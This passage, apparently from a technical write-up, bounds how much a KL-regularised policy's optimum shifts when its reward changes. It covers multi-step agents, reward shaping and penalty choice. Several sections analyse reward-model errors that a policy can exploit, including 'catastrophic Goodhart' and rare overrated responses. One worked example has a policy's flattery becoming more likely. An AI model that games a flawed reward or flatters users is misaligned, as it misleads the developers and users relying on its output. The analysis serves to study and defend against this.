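Both limits use δ, the largest change in reward on any response, including responses that nobody sampled. If a revised reward model raises the score of the harmful response by 0.5, then δ is at least 0.5, even if scores on ordinary responses moved by less than 0.01.

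### Many steps

The one-step proof relied on J being concave in the policy. This concavity fails when an agent acts repeatedly, because the policy also determines which states the agent visits. Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues (2022) note in *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized MDPs with Neural Network Approximation* that the penalised objective is then non-linear and generally non-convex in the policy. The multi-step proof therefore tracks the change in q first, then converts it into a change in policy.

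With a KL penalty, the Bellman equation has a smoothed maximum in place of the ordinary one:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ β · log Σ π_ref(a′|s′) · exp( q(s′, a′)/β ) ]

The right-hand side, as a function of q, is the soft Bellman operator. Suppose every q rises by at most D. Each exponential then grows by a factor of at most exp(D/β), and so does their sum. The logarithm of the sum therefore rises by at most D/β, and β times the logarithm rises by at most D. The same argument works for a fall. After discounting, the change is at most γD, so the operator is a contraction. Just as without a penalty, D ≤ δ + γD, so D ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

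β doesn't appear in this limit. The same separation occurs in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), which studies large populations where each agent's incentives depend on what the rest of the population is doing. There too, the penalty strength has no part in the bound on how far q moves and enters only when softmax turns q into a policy.

The second step is the one-step result again, with q in place of r and δ/(1 − γ) in place of δ. In every state,

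TV ≤ δ/( 2β(1 − γ) )

Xu proves this for an entropy bonus by differentiating the softmax. When the scores move by at most one unit, the summed absolute change in the probabilities is at most 4p(1 − p)/β to first order, where p is the total probability of the actions whose scores rise. This bound is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/β. TV is half the summed change, so it is at most 1/(2β) to first order. The bound also holds for a KL penalty, because the extra reward term β · log π_ref is the same before and after the change and so does not affect δ.

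The theorem also covers training on several rewards at once. Xu models this as a weighted average of the rewards, with weights that may differ between states but must sum to 1. Here δ is the largest change in any one of the rewards. The weights must stay fixed when the rewards change. Xu acknowledges that the proof no longer applies if the system learns the weights during training.

*Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier version of the argument. The paper studies when an agent that has mastered one task has a good starting point for a slightly different one, and it bounds the change in the probability of any single action by δ/(β(1 − γ)). Xu's bound is half that size and covers any set of actions.

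With β = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the linear bound is 0.5 in each state, compared with 0.005 for a one-step problem with the same β and δ. At δ = 0.002, the linear bound reaches 1 and is vacuous. For δ = 0.001 and a span of 0.002, the sharper bound, tanh(span/(4β(1 − γ))), is 0.462.

An agent can move this far. Suppose it must choose permanently between two suppliers, and the new reward adds 0.001 to each step with the first and subtracts 0.001 from each step with the second. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, the difference in q between the two choices changes by 0.2, which multiplies the odds of choosing the first supplier by exp(2), or 7.4. If the probability of choosing that supplier was 0.269, it rises to 0.731, a TV of 0.462.

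The bound is far too loose when actions have no lasting consequences. In the invoice example, the agent's decision did not affect which invoice came next. A reward change may therefore alter the value of the future, but by the same amount whether the agent pays or queries, and adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. The one-step bound of 0.005 then applies, even though γ is 0.99. An assessment of a real agent should therefore consider how much its actions affect what happens later, as well as how long it runs.

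The limit on odds also has a multi-step form. In any state, the odds between two actions change by a factor of at most exp(2δ/(β(1 − γ))), which is 7.4 for the numbers above. Li and colleagues use the closely related fact that the log-probability of an action changes by at most 2δ/(β(1 − γ)).

### Shifts in the states visited

Small changes to a policy in each state can add up to a large change in which states the agent reaches. Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between the old and new policies is at most t in every state, and both agents start from the same distribution over states. Li and colleagues split the difference between the agents' state distributions after h steps into two parts: the difference that already existed after h − 1 steps, which the environment cannot enlarge, and the difference added by the latest action, which is at most t. The TV between the distributions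 after h steps is therefore at most ht.

(At this step, Li and colleagues cite their limit for single actions, although the argument needs a limit on the sum over all actions. Xu's softmax result supplies one with the same constant, so the conclusion stands.)

Weighting later steps by the discount factor gives a limit of tγ/(1 − γ) on the TV between the discounted state visits, where t is the per-state TV. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) has the same factor, γ/(1 − γ), in a setting that allows infinitely many states and actions. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so a per-state TV of 0.005 allows a shift of up to 0.495 in the states visited.

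A slightly different argument avoids limits above 1. Run the two agents side by side and make their random choices agree as often as possible. They choose differently at any step with probability at most t, so they are still together after h steps with probability at least (1 − t)^h. Discounting gives a limit of

γt / (1 − γ + γt)

This is 0.331 for t = 0.005 and 0.980 for t = 0.5, the limit from the multi-step example. In the second case, the new agent could spend almost all of its time in states that the old one rarely visited.

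Substituting the per-state bound for t in the simpler formula gives a limit of δγ/(2β(1 − γ)²) on the shift in state visits. The effective horizon appears squared in this limit, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, keeping the limit below 0.1 requires a δ of about 0.000002. Few developers could claim to know their reward that precisely, so for long tasks the worst-case bound will usually be vacuous unless they can show that the agent's actions have short-lived effects.

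### Rewards for whole responses

Xu treats each token as a separate action and discounts later ones. The multi-step bound then seems too loose to be useful. It is 50 with γ = 0.999, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and infinite without discounting.

But many language models receive one score for the whole response, so the right bound for them is the one-step bound, with the whole response as the action. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so without discounting, a penalty on every token adds up to the whole-response KL in J. The TV between the two optimal distributions over complete responses is then at most δ/(2β), where δ is the largest change in the score of a complete response. For the numbers above, this bound is 0.05 regardless of the response's length.

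The multi-step bound is much larger because it allows the reward to change by δ at every token, while a single final score can change only once. If the reward changes by 0.01 on each of 500 tokens, the total for the response can change by 5, and the one-step bound with δ = 5 is 25. Treating the response as one action therefore helps only when the total change is small.

Small shifts in the choice of each token don't accumulate here either. After any opening text, the value of a possible next token is a smoothed average over the final scores of its continuations, so it changes by at most δ. The TV between the old and new next-token distributions is therefore also at most 0.05. The one-step proof shows that the distribution over complete responses moves by at most 0.05 too, whereas adding up the per-token limits over 500 tokens would give a bound of 25.

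The linear bound extends to conversations and to agents that use tools, if the policy can condition on the full history and the KL penalty has no discount. We can then write the objective in terms of the probability of each complete transcript. The probabilities of the user's or tool's replies cancel in the KL because they are the same under both policies. The transcript distributions that the agent can produce form a convex set, because the agent can reproduce any mixture of two policies by conditioning on the history. The earlier proof requires only these properties, so the TV distance over transcripts is at most δ/(2β), where δ is now the largest change in the total reward for one transcript.

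### Two imperfectly trained policies

Suppose the old policy stops with an optimality gap of ε₁ under the old reward and the new policy with a gap of ε₂ under the new one. The limit on the TV between them is again a sum, now with the limit on the distance between the optima added:

TV ≤ √(ε₁/(2β)) + δ/(2β) + √(ε₂/(2β))

If the gap is 0.002 in both runs and δ is 0.01, the sum at β = 1 is 0.032 + 0.005 + 0.032, or 0.068 before rounding the terms. At β = 0.1 it is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25, and at β = 0.01 it is 0.32 + 0.50 + 0.32, which exceeds 1 and is therefore vacuous. The middle term grows faster as the penalty weakens because it is proportional to 1/β, while the others are proportional to 1/√β. At β = 0.1, however, four-fifths of the sum comes from imperfect training. Reducing the sum to 0.10 with the same β and δ would require both gaps to fall to 0.000125, a sixteenth of their assumed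 size.

With many prompts, the same formula bounds the average TV, provided both runs use the same distribution of prompts and δ covers all of them. For agents that act over many steps, the terms can't be added directly, because each gap gives an average over the states its own policy visits, and the two policies may visit different states. A combined bound also needs an assumption about how much the states they visit overlap.

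Imperfect training also undermines the limit on rare behaviours. In the earlier example, the optimum gives a harmful response once in a million times. At β = 0.1, a reward change with δ = 0.01 can raise that probability by at most 22%. But a training gap of 0.002 corresponds to a KL of 0.02 from the optimum, and a policy at that distance could give the harmful response 0.29% of the time, about 2,900 times as often as the optimum.

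## Measuring how large a reward change is

The bounds on the shift in the optimum assume we know the size of the reward change Δ(y), measured by δ or by the span. Developers who edit a written rule can read both numbers off the edit. For example, a new penalty of 0.01 on responses over 500 words has a span of 0.01. But if they retrain a reward model on new human ratings, every score may change, and nobody can list the changes.

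### Why the bounds need the largest change

Since the new optimum reweights each response by exp(Δ/β), a rare response can become common if its reward rises enough. Suppose a response has probability p under the old optimum, its reward rises by Δ, and no other reward changes. Its new probability reaches one half when

Δ = β · log( (1 − p)/p )

which is about β · log(1/p) for small p. At β = 0.1, a response that the old policy gave once in a million times needs an increase of only 1.38. A particular 100-token response with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ needs 9.2. The required increase grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so a bound that ignores probabilities has to allow for the largest change wherever it occurs.

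Sampling can't establish δ. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a reward model can receive more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ different token sequences, far too many to search. If 3,000 responses sampled from the old policy show no change in reward, then with 95% confidence the reward has changed on less than 0.1% of that policy's responses, but those changes could be any size. Knowing the range of the reward does limit their size, but the limit is usually loose. If rewards always lie between 0 and 1, the span of a change is at most 2, and at β = 0.1 the tanh limit on TV is 0.9999.

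An assumption about the reward model can give a better limit on δ. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) considers the ratio of the squared difference between two rewards on a single response to their mean squared difference on responses from the reference policy. D² is the largest value of this ratio over all responses and all the rewards under consideration, so δ is at most D times the root-mean-square change. If the rewards are linear in d features, a well-chosen reference policy makes D² of order d. For example, if D² = 100 and the root-mean-square change is 0.01, δ is at most 0.1.

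But if two of the rewards differ only on 0.1% of the reference policy's responses, D² is at least 1,000. Neural reward models can presumably differ only on much rarer sets of responses. A large D² also increases the number of samples needed to learn the reward. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, Zhao and colleagues need the larger of D²/β² and 1/(βε) samples to reach an optimality gap of ε. With D² = 1,000, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.002, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 5,000.

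### Changes that cost nothing

Adding a constant to the reward still leaves the policy unchanged even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt, because the policy for each prompt has its own normalising factor Z. This matters for learned reward models, which developers often fit to people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, assuming that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in score. These choices don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt, so two reward models that fit the data equally well can differ by a large constant on any prompt.

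Suppose a new reward model raises scores by 2.0 to 2.1 on one prompt and lowers them by 0.95 to 1.00 on another. Then δ is 2.1, and at β = 0.1 the linear bound is 10.5, which is useless because TV cannot exceed 1. The spans are only 0.1 and 0.05, which limit the TV to 0.245 on the first prompt and 0.124 on the second.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if there is no penalty. With a penalty, it changes the effective β, which can happen when a training algorithm rescales rewards. In the business plan example at β = 0.1, doubling both rewards raises the probability of flattery from 0.405 to 0.649.

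Multi-step problems allow another kind of reward change that leaves the optimal policy the same. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof for the case without a penalty. Over T steps, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, which leaves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes over an infinite horizon if Φ is bounded, and the second is the same for every policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) also proves a converse, that any other kind of change except positive linear rescaling may make the resulting policy suboptimal unless more is known about the environment.

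For example, suppose γ is 0.99 and developers give a potential of 10 to the state "task half done" and 0 to all others. The agent gains 9.9 on entering that state, loses 0.1 for each step it stays there, and loses 10 when it leaves. Entering and then leaving adds 9.9 − 0.99 × 10 = 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this result is often misstated. Single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping. If the developers gave 9.9 for entering and subtracted nothing for leaving, an agent that entered and left every two steps would collect a discounted total of about 497.

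The result still holds with the penalty. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove it for entropy bonuses in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), and the proof carries over to a KL penalty. Lowering every q in state s′ by Φ(s′) lowers the smoothed maximum there by Φ(s′). In the soft Bellman equation this cancels the added γΦ(s′), so the new solution is the old q(s, a) minus Φ(s). The q-values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the softmax doesn't change. In the half-done example at β = 0.1, the worst-case bound on the TV in each state is 5,000, but the true TV is zero.

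The potential Φ must be zero wherever an episode ends, or the last term doesn't cancel. A developer can therefore reward a language model, token by token, for partial text that looks promising, if Φ is zero for every finished response. Without discounting, these rewards add up to −Φ(prompt), which is another constant for each prompt.

With an entropy bonus and a fixed environment, nothing else is free. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise every reward that leads to a given penalised optimum, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula

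r(s, a) = β · log π*(a|s) + f(s) − γ · E[ f(s′) ]

for an arbitrary function f. Any two rewards with the same optimum therefore differ by a shaping term, averaged over the next state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where changes on events of probability zero are free as well.

Some reward changes leave the optimal policy unchanged only under certain transition probabilities, because their effect is averaged over next states. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and a new reward is 10 higher for A and 10 lower for B. The mean change is zero, so the optimal policy stays the same. If A later becomes nine times as likely as B, the mean change is 8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two rewards that are equivalent in the training environment can differ by any amount wherever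 the transition probabilities differ. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy whatever the transition probabilities are, because the shaping terms cancel without depending on them.

### An exact formula for the shift

The largest change gives an upper limit on the shift, but two averages give its exact size in KL. The earlier formula for π₂(y)/π₁(y) has the logarithm Δ(y)/β − log C. Averaging this over responses from the new optimum π₂ gives KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) = E₂[Δ]/β − log C. Averaging its negative over responses from the old optimum π₁ gives KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) = log C − E₁[Δ]/β. Adding the two removes C:

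KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) = ( E₂[Δ] − E₁[Δ] ) / β

In the business plan example at β = 0.1, the mean reward change is 0.019 under the old optimum and 0.083 under the new one. The difference divided by β is 0.641, which equals the sum of the two KL divergences between the optima, 0.379 and 0.262. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each divergence shows that the TV distance is at most half the square root of this sum. That gives a bound of 0.400, compared with 0.462 from the span. The true TV distance is 0.320.

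For agents that act repeatedly, the soft sub-optimality lemma of Mei and colleagues gives a similar identity. The difference between the two policies' mean discounted totals of Δ equals β/(1 − γ) times the sum of two average KL divergences. Each average is weighted by how often the policy in the divergence's first argument visits each state. Both sides of the identity are zero when Δ is a shaping term.

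The identity involves a mean over the new optimum's responses, which cannot be measured directly from a sample of old responses. The mean of Δ over old responses alone gives no information about the shift, because adding a constant to Δ can give that mean any value without changing the shift.

### Agreement on 99.9% of outputs

Suppose an old and a new reward model agree on 99.9% of the old optimum's responses to a prompt, and the new model adds 5 to the scores of the other 0.1%. The mean change in reward over the old optimum's responses is 0.005. A sample of 100 of these responses has about a 90% chance of containing none that the two models score differently.

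| β | New probability of the 0.1% | Mean change, old optimum | Mean change, new optimum | Sum of the two KLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0027 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | 0.129 | 0.005 | 0.647 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.957 | 0.005 | 4.78 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 5.00 | 50 |

The old mean is the same in every row, but the new policy ranges from almost unchanged to almost entirely different. If the new model had instead scored the 0.1% of responses lower by 5, the span would still have been 5, but those responses would have become even rarer and the TV could not have exceeded 0.001.

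The effect also depends on how the disagreement is spread over prompts. If the 0.1% consists of every response to one prompt in a thousand, the change of 5 shifts the reward of all responses to that prompt equally and causes no loss. A single average over all the scores doesn't distinguish this case from one where the disagreement affects only some of the responses to each prompt.

Small changes spread over all responses are easier to handle. Suppose Δ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ over the old optimum's responses. Reweighting those responses by exp(Δ/β) raises the mean of Δ by σ²/β and leaves the shape of its distribution unchanged. With σ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the mean rises by 0.025, which is half a standard deviation, and the TV between the old and new optima is 0.197. The worst-case bound is useless here because a normal variable has no largest value.

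At β = 0.01 the same σ moves the mean by five standard deviations. Most of the new policy's responses would then come from a region that held fewer than one in a million of the old policy's responses. A sample of 10,000 old responses is too small to show whether the distribution is still normal that far out, so an estimate from the mean and variance is only safe when σ is small compared with β.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

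Kwa and colleagues study the case where that far region contains very large scores. They write the learned reward as the true utility of a response plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have both an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

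The proof raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, so those rewards contribute at least c to the mean. The table shows this construction for c = 10, with one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed reference.

| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL if the old probability was t⁻³ | KL if the old probability was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
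| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the policy can gain any fixed amount c of reward while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The objective J therefore has no maximum at any β, and the bounds on the distance between two optima no longer apply. Likewise, if the reward change Δ is heavy-tailed under the old optimum, the new reward has no optimum, however small the mean of Δ.

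Kwa and colleagues show that if true utility is light-tailed and the error makes the learned reward heavy-tailed, a policy can have arbitrarily high reward and a KL near zero while its utility is no better than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They don't claim that training will find such a policy. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β falls.

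Their experiments on two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, mostly suggest light tails. Both models' scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with high scores under the larger model. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. At any β above about 0.002, the KL penalty would exceed that gain.

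These results don't rule out a heavy tail, since the search covered a tiny part of the space. A model with a finite context has finitely many inputs, so its reward is bounded and J has a maximum, but with effectively heavy tails that maximum could lie among extreme responses. Clipping the reward prevents this, but it can also remove useful incentives. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would no longer have an incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

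Light tails are not enough either if the error depends on utility, and Kwa and colleagues think such dependence is likely in practice. In their example, utility is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Choosing responses with ever higher scores then favours mediocre responses, those with utility between −1 and 1, that have large positive errors. They give the limit of mean utility as 0, but it should be 1, because a response at the top of that range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. If the error were independent of utility, mean utility would grow without limit.

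### Reward error after the policy moves

Reward models can look accurate on their own data but fail on outputs from the policy they are used to train. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Tang, Chen and He (2026) bound the difference between the objective a developer measures and the objective under the target reward, which the learned reward is supposed to match. Their bound, in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, is the sum of three terms: sampling error, error in the learned reward, and error from clipping the log-ratios used to estimate the KL divergence.

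By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most κ√L. Here L is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the distribution its training data came from, and κ² is the average, over that distribution, of the squared ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the data distribution. The bound requires κ to be finite, so the policy must give zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the data distribution.

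For example, the target reward might be 0.5 for every response, while the learned reward wrongly scores 1 on 0.1% of the reference policy's responses. If the training data also came from the reference policy, L is 0.00025, a root-mean-square error of only 0.016. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy for the learned reward produces a mis-scored response with probability 0.957. κ is then 30.2 and the bound is 0.478. To three decimal places, this equals the amount by which the learned reward overestimates the policy's expected reward, which is nearly half the reward scale.

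The sampling term depends on the clipping threshold. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, 95% confidence and log-ratios clipped at ±10, it is 0.14. The log-ratios in this example are 6.9 and −3.1, so clipping at ±10 causes no error. Clipping at ±5 would reduce the sampling term to 0.11 but add a clipping error of 0.089, which more data would not remove.

The bound applies to a policy fixed before the evaluation, and choosing between policies on the same data requires a looser bound. A developer also can't compute L, because nobody observes the target reward. When comparing two learned rewards, the developer can use the old one in place of the target. L is then the mean squared change in reward, which anyone with both models can estimate. But κ still depends on the new policy, so the developer has to train that policy.

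### A procedure for measuring the change

These results suggest how to measure a reward change in practice:

1. Train a trial policy on the new reward with the β intended for the real run. For each of a set of prompts, sample responses from both the old policy and the trial policy, and score them all with both rewards. For an agent, compare total rewards over whole transcripts, so that shaping terms cancel.
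2. Subtract from each Δ the median change on old responses to the same prompt. For each policy separately, report the mean, the span, and upper quantiles such as the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. A 99.9th percentile on old responses that approaches 6.9β is a warning, since log 1,000 is 6.9 and responses that rare could come to dominate.
3. Divide the difference between the two means by β to estimate the sum of the KL divergences. The difference should not be negative by more than the two runs' optimality gaps combined. If it is, at least one run stopped further from its optimum than its developers believed.
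4. Search for responses with a large Δ, using an automatic search like that of Kwa and colleagues as well as people who try to exploit the new reward. Record each response's log-probability under the old policy. One with log-probability −ℓ needs a Δ of about βℓ to become common.

The largest Δ found this way is a lower bound on the true maximum. Even if a short trial run shows no problem, the search is still needed, because the trial may never sample a response that a longer run would find and reinforce.

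## Choosing the penalty and its strength

A developer who expects the reward to change can choose β in advance. The optimum shifts by a TV of at most δ/(2β), so to keep the shift at or below a target t, the developer needs

β ≥ δ/(2t)

If rewards may change by up to 0.1 and the two optima must stay within a TV of 0.1 of each other, β must be at least 0.5, or 0.498 using the tanh bound. Imperfect training raises this minimum. If both runs may stop with an optimality gap of 0.002, β must be at least 1.19 to keep the three-term limit from the section on reward changes below 0.1. For an agent that acts repeatedly with γ = 0.99, the per-state bound gives a minimum β of 50 even with perfect training.

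### What stability costs

A strong penalty holds the policy near the reference, which costs reward. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, put a ceiling on the loss by comparing two policies. Let r_max be the highest reward for a prompt, and let p be the total probability that the reference gives to the responses that earn it. A policy that gives only those responses, in the reference's proportions, multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/p. Its KL from the reference is therefore log(1/p), and no other policy confined to the best responses has a smaller KL. Since π* maximises J,

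E_π*[r] − β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ r_max − β · log(1/p)

KL is never negative, so dropping it from the left-hand side keeps the inequality true:

r_max − E_π*[r] ≤ β · log(1/p)

With β set to δ/(2t), the ceiling becomes δ · log(1/p)/(2t), so halving the permitted shift doubles it.

Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and the reference policy's programs pass 10% of the time. Under the optimal policy, the odds of passing are (1/9) exp(1/β). The last column below uses the tanh bound with δ = 0.1.

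| β | Pass rate | Reward lost | Ceiling on loss | Largest shift for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.77 | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.55 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.0004 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

At β = 0.5 the developer gets the guarantee but loses more than half the available reward. At β = 0.1 the policy almost always passes, but the guarantee is weak.

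At β = 0.1, the choice among passing programs becomes fragile, but the pass rate does not. If a revised reward gives 0.9 for passing and 0.1 for failing, the pass rate drops only from 99.96% to 99.70% at β = 0.1, compared with a drop from 45% to 35% at β = 0.5. Now suppose half of the reference's passing programs are heavily commented, and the new reward adds 0.1 to those and subtracts 0.1 from the other passing ones. The commented share of all responses rises from 50% to 88% at β = 0.1, but only from 23% to 27% at β = 0.5. A developer who cares only about passing can therefore use a weak penalty here, but one who also cares how the programs are written can't rely on a weak penalty.

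### Tasks the reference rarely solves

When rewards range from 0 to 1, they can multiply the reference policy's odds of passing by at most exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5. This increase is useful if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, but nearly useless if it passes 0.1% of the time.

| Reference pass rate | Pass rate at β = 0.5 | β that gives a 90% pass rate | Largest shift at that β, for δ = 0.1 |
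|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 0.228 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.110 | 0.43 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0007% | 0.062 | 0.66 |

The penalty applies in the same way to rare behaviour that the developer wants and rare behaviour that a scoring mistake favours. Making a rare success common requires multiplying its odds by a large factor, and a β small enough to do that also magnifies the effect of every other difference in reward.

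This matters less when δ is smaller relative to the reward for success. If δ is 0.01 instead of 0.1, a β of 0.05 keeps the shift below 0.1 and still lets training make a one-in-a-million success almost certain.

A better reference helps. If training on worked solutions raises the reference pass rate from 0.1% to 10%, the β that gives a 90% pass rate roughly doubles. The old and new runs must then both use the improved reference, because the bound assumes that they share one.

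### How the loss falls as β shrinks

The ceiling β · log(1/p) falls in proportion to β, but in the coding example the true loss fell much faster, from 0.55 to 0.0004. Müller and Cayci prove that this happens in general for entropy and KL penalties. Let Δ now be the smallest gap, over all states, between the q of the best action and the q of an action that is not optimal. Both the reward lost and the KL from the unpenalised optimum to the penalised one then shrink like exp(−Δ/β), multiplied by powers of 1/β. Their upper and lower bounds match, so the exponent cannot be improved.

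The powers of 1/β can dominate the bound at realistic penalty strengths. For the coding task, the upper bound on the loss is 0.05 at β = 0.1. But for an agent with γ = 0.99, a uniform reference, and two actions per state, exactly one of them optimal, 1/β is raised to a power of about 69. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most 1 per step on average. Even with Δ = 1, the bound on this loss drops below 1 only when β is below about 0.0023.

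The smaller the lead, the lower β must be before the exponential fall begins. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 0.01, the choice is still close to even at β = 0.1, and β has to drop to about 0.0022 before the worse response's share reaches 1%. The loss in reward is only 0.005 at β = 0.1, because the responses are worth nearly the same. For a given β, the loss with two equally likely responses is largest when the lead is 1.28β, where it reaches 0.28β. A developer who doesn't know the lead therefore can't count on the loss shrinking faster than β. Müller and Cayci acknowledge that Δ can't be known in practice without first solving the problem.

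If a policy starts from even odds between two responses, making it decisive enough to give the better one 99% of the time requires β to be at most the lead divided by 4.6. The stability guarantee requires β to be at least δ/(2t). Both conditions can hold only if the lead is at least 2.3δ/t, which is 23δ when the target shift t is 0.1.

Müller and Cayci show that as β shrinks to zero, the optimum converges to whichever of the best policies is closest to the reference in KL. In a one-step problem where several responses tie for best, this policy keeps the reference's proportions among them, so shrinking β does not narrow the policy to a single response.

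### Other penalties on the policy

KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which measure departure from the reference by

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, study penalties of this kind in reinforcement learning. One group, the Tsallis divergences, uses

f(u) = (u^α − αu + α − 1) / (α(α − 1))

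This divergence becomes KL as α approaches 1, and α = 2 gives half the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ (π − π_ref)²/π_ref. With a uniform reference, these divergences correspond to entropy bonuses, as KL does. All of them have f″(1) = 1, so at a given β they penalise small departures from the reference equally, but their penalties differ greatly for rare responses, as the coding task shows.

| Penalty | Pass rate at β = 0.5, from 10% | Pass rate at β = 0.5, from 0.1% | Pass rate at β = 0.1, from 0.1% | Divergence if the policy always gives a one-in-a-million response |
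|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, α = 1/2 | 56% | 15% | 96% | 4.0 |
| KL | 45% | 0.7% | 96% | 13.8 |
| Half chi-squared | 28% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 500,000 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Labbi and colleagues also cover, is even more lenient. It can never exceed 1.39 in their scaling, so at any β below 0.72, a policy at the reference would gain by switching entirely to a response whose reward is 1 above the policy's current average, however rarely the reference produces it.

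Chi-squared gives the strongest protection against a reward change that favours rare behaviour. Its optimal policy, for the half chi-squared penalty, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · max( 0, 1 + (r(y) − c)/β )

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The dependence on reward is linear where KL's is exponential. A reward change can alter the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) by at most span/β, because c moves by an amount between the smallest and largest change in reward. With δ = 10β, a response that the reference gives once in a million can therefore gain at most 0.00002 in probability. Under KL, a response that the old optimum gave that rarely could become almost certain.

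The drawbacks of chi-squared are the last pass rate in the table's bottom row and sparsity. Labbi and colleagues note that Tsallis divergences with α above 1 can set some probabilities to exactly zero. Suppose the reference policy adds a safety warning half the time. Under half chi-squared, the warning disappears once its reward is 2β below the alternative's, while KL would keep it in 12% of responses. Chi-squared therefore limits how common a rare behaviour can become, but lacks KL's limit on how quickly a common one can fade.

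The general bound on the shift requires a convexity constant and the distance measure that the constant applies to. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for entropy extends to Tsallis divergences with α between 1 and 2, and gives a constant of β when distance is measured as the summed difference in probability. The limit δ/(2β) therefore also holds for half chi-squared. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) uses strong convexity at α = 2 to apply the theory of Geist and colleagues to that penalty. *Dual Averaging on Compactly-Supported Distributions And Application to No-Regret Learning* (2015) cites a version of Pinsker's inequality for f-divergences, D_f ≥ (f″(1)/2) · TV². For KL, this lower bound is a quarter of the one in Pinsker's own inequality.

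As with KL, these inequalities hold in only one direction. *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) proves that none of them can be reversed when f is strongly convex, as it is for chi-squared.

For α below 1, the constant depends on the probability of the reference's rarest response. If the reference gives one of two responses with probability 0.001, the constant at α = 1/2 is 0.44β, so the limit on the shift is 2.3 times as loose as KL's. Labbi and colleagues' bound on how fast the policy changes with its scores also worsens when the smallest reference probability falls.

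Results on speed seem to conflict because they measure different things. Müller and Cayci prove that, as β shrinks, the reward lost at the optimum falls only like β² for Tsallis entropy with α = 1/2, and only like β for a log-barrier penalty. It falls faster for ordinary entropy. Labbi and colleagues instead bound the number of samples training needs to come within ε of the best unpenalised reward. Their bound grows exponentially in 1/ε for ordinary entropy with a softmax policy, but polynomially for Tsallis penalties with α between 0 and 1, provided the policy uses a matching replacement for softmax.

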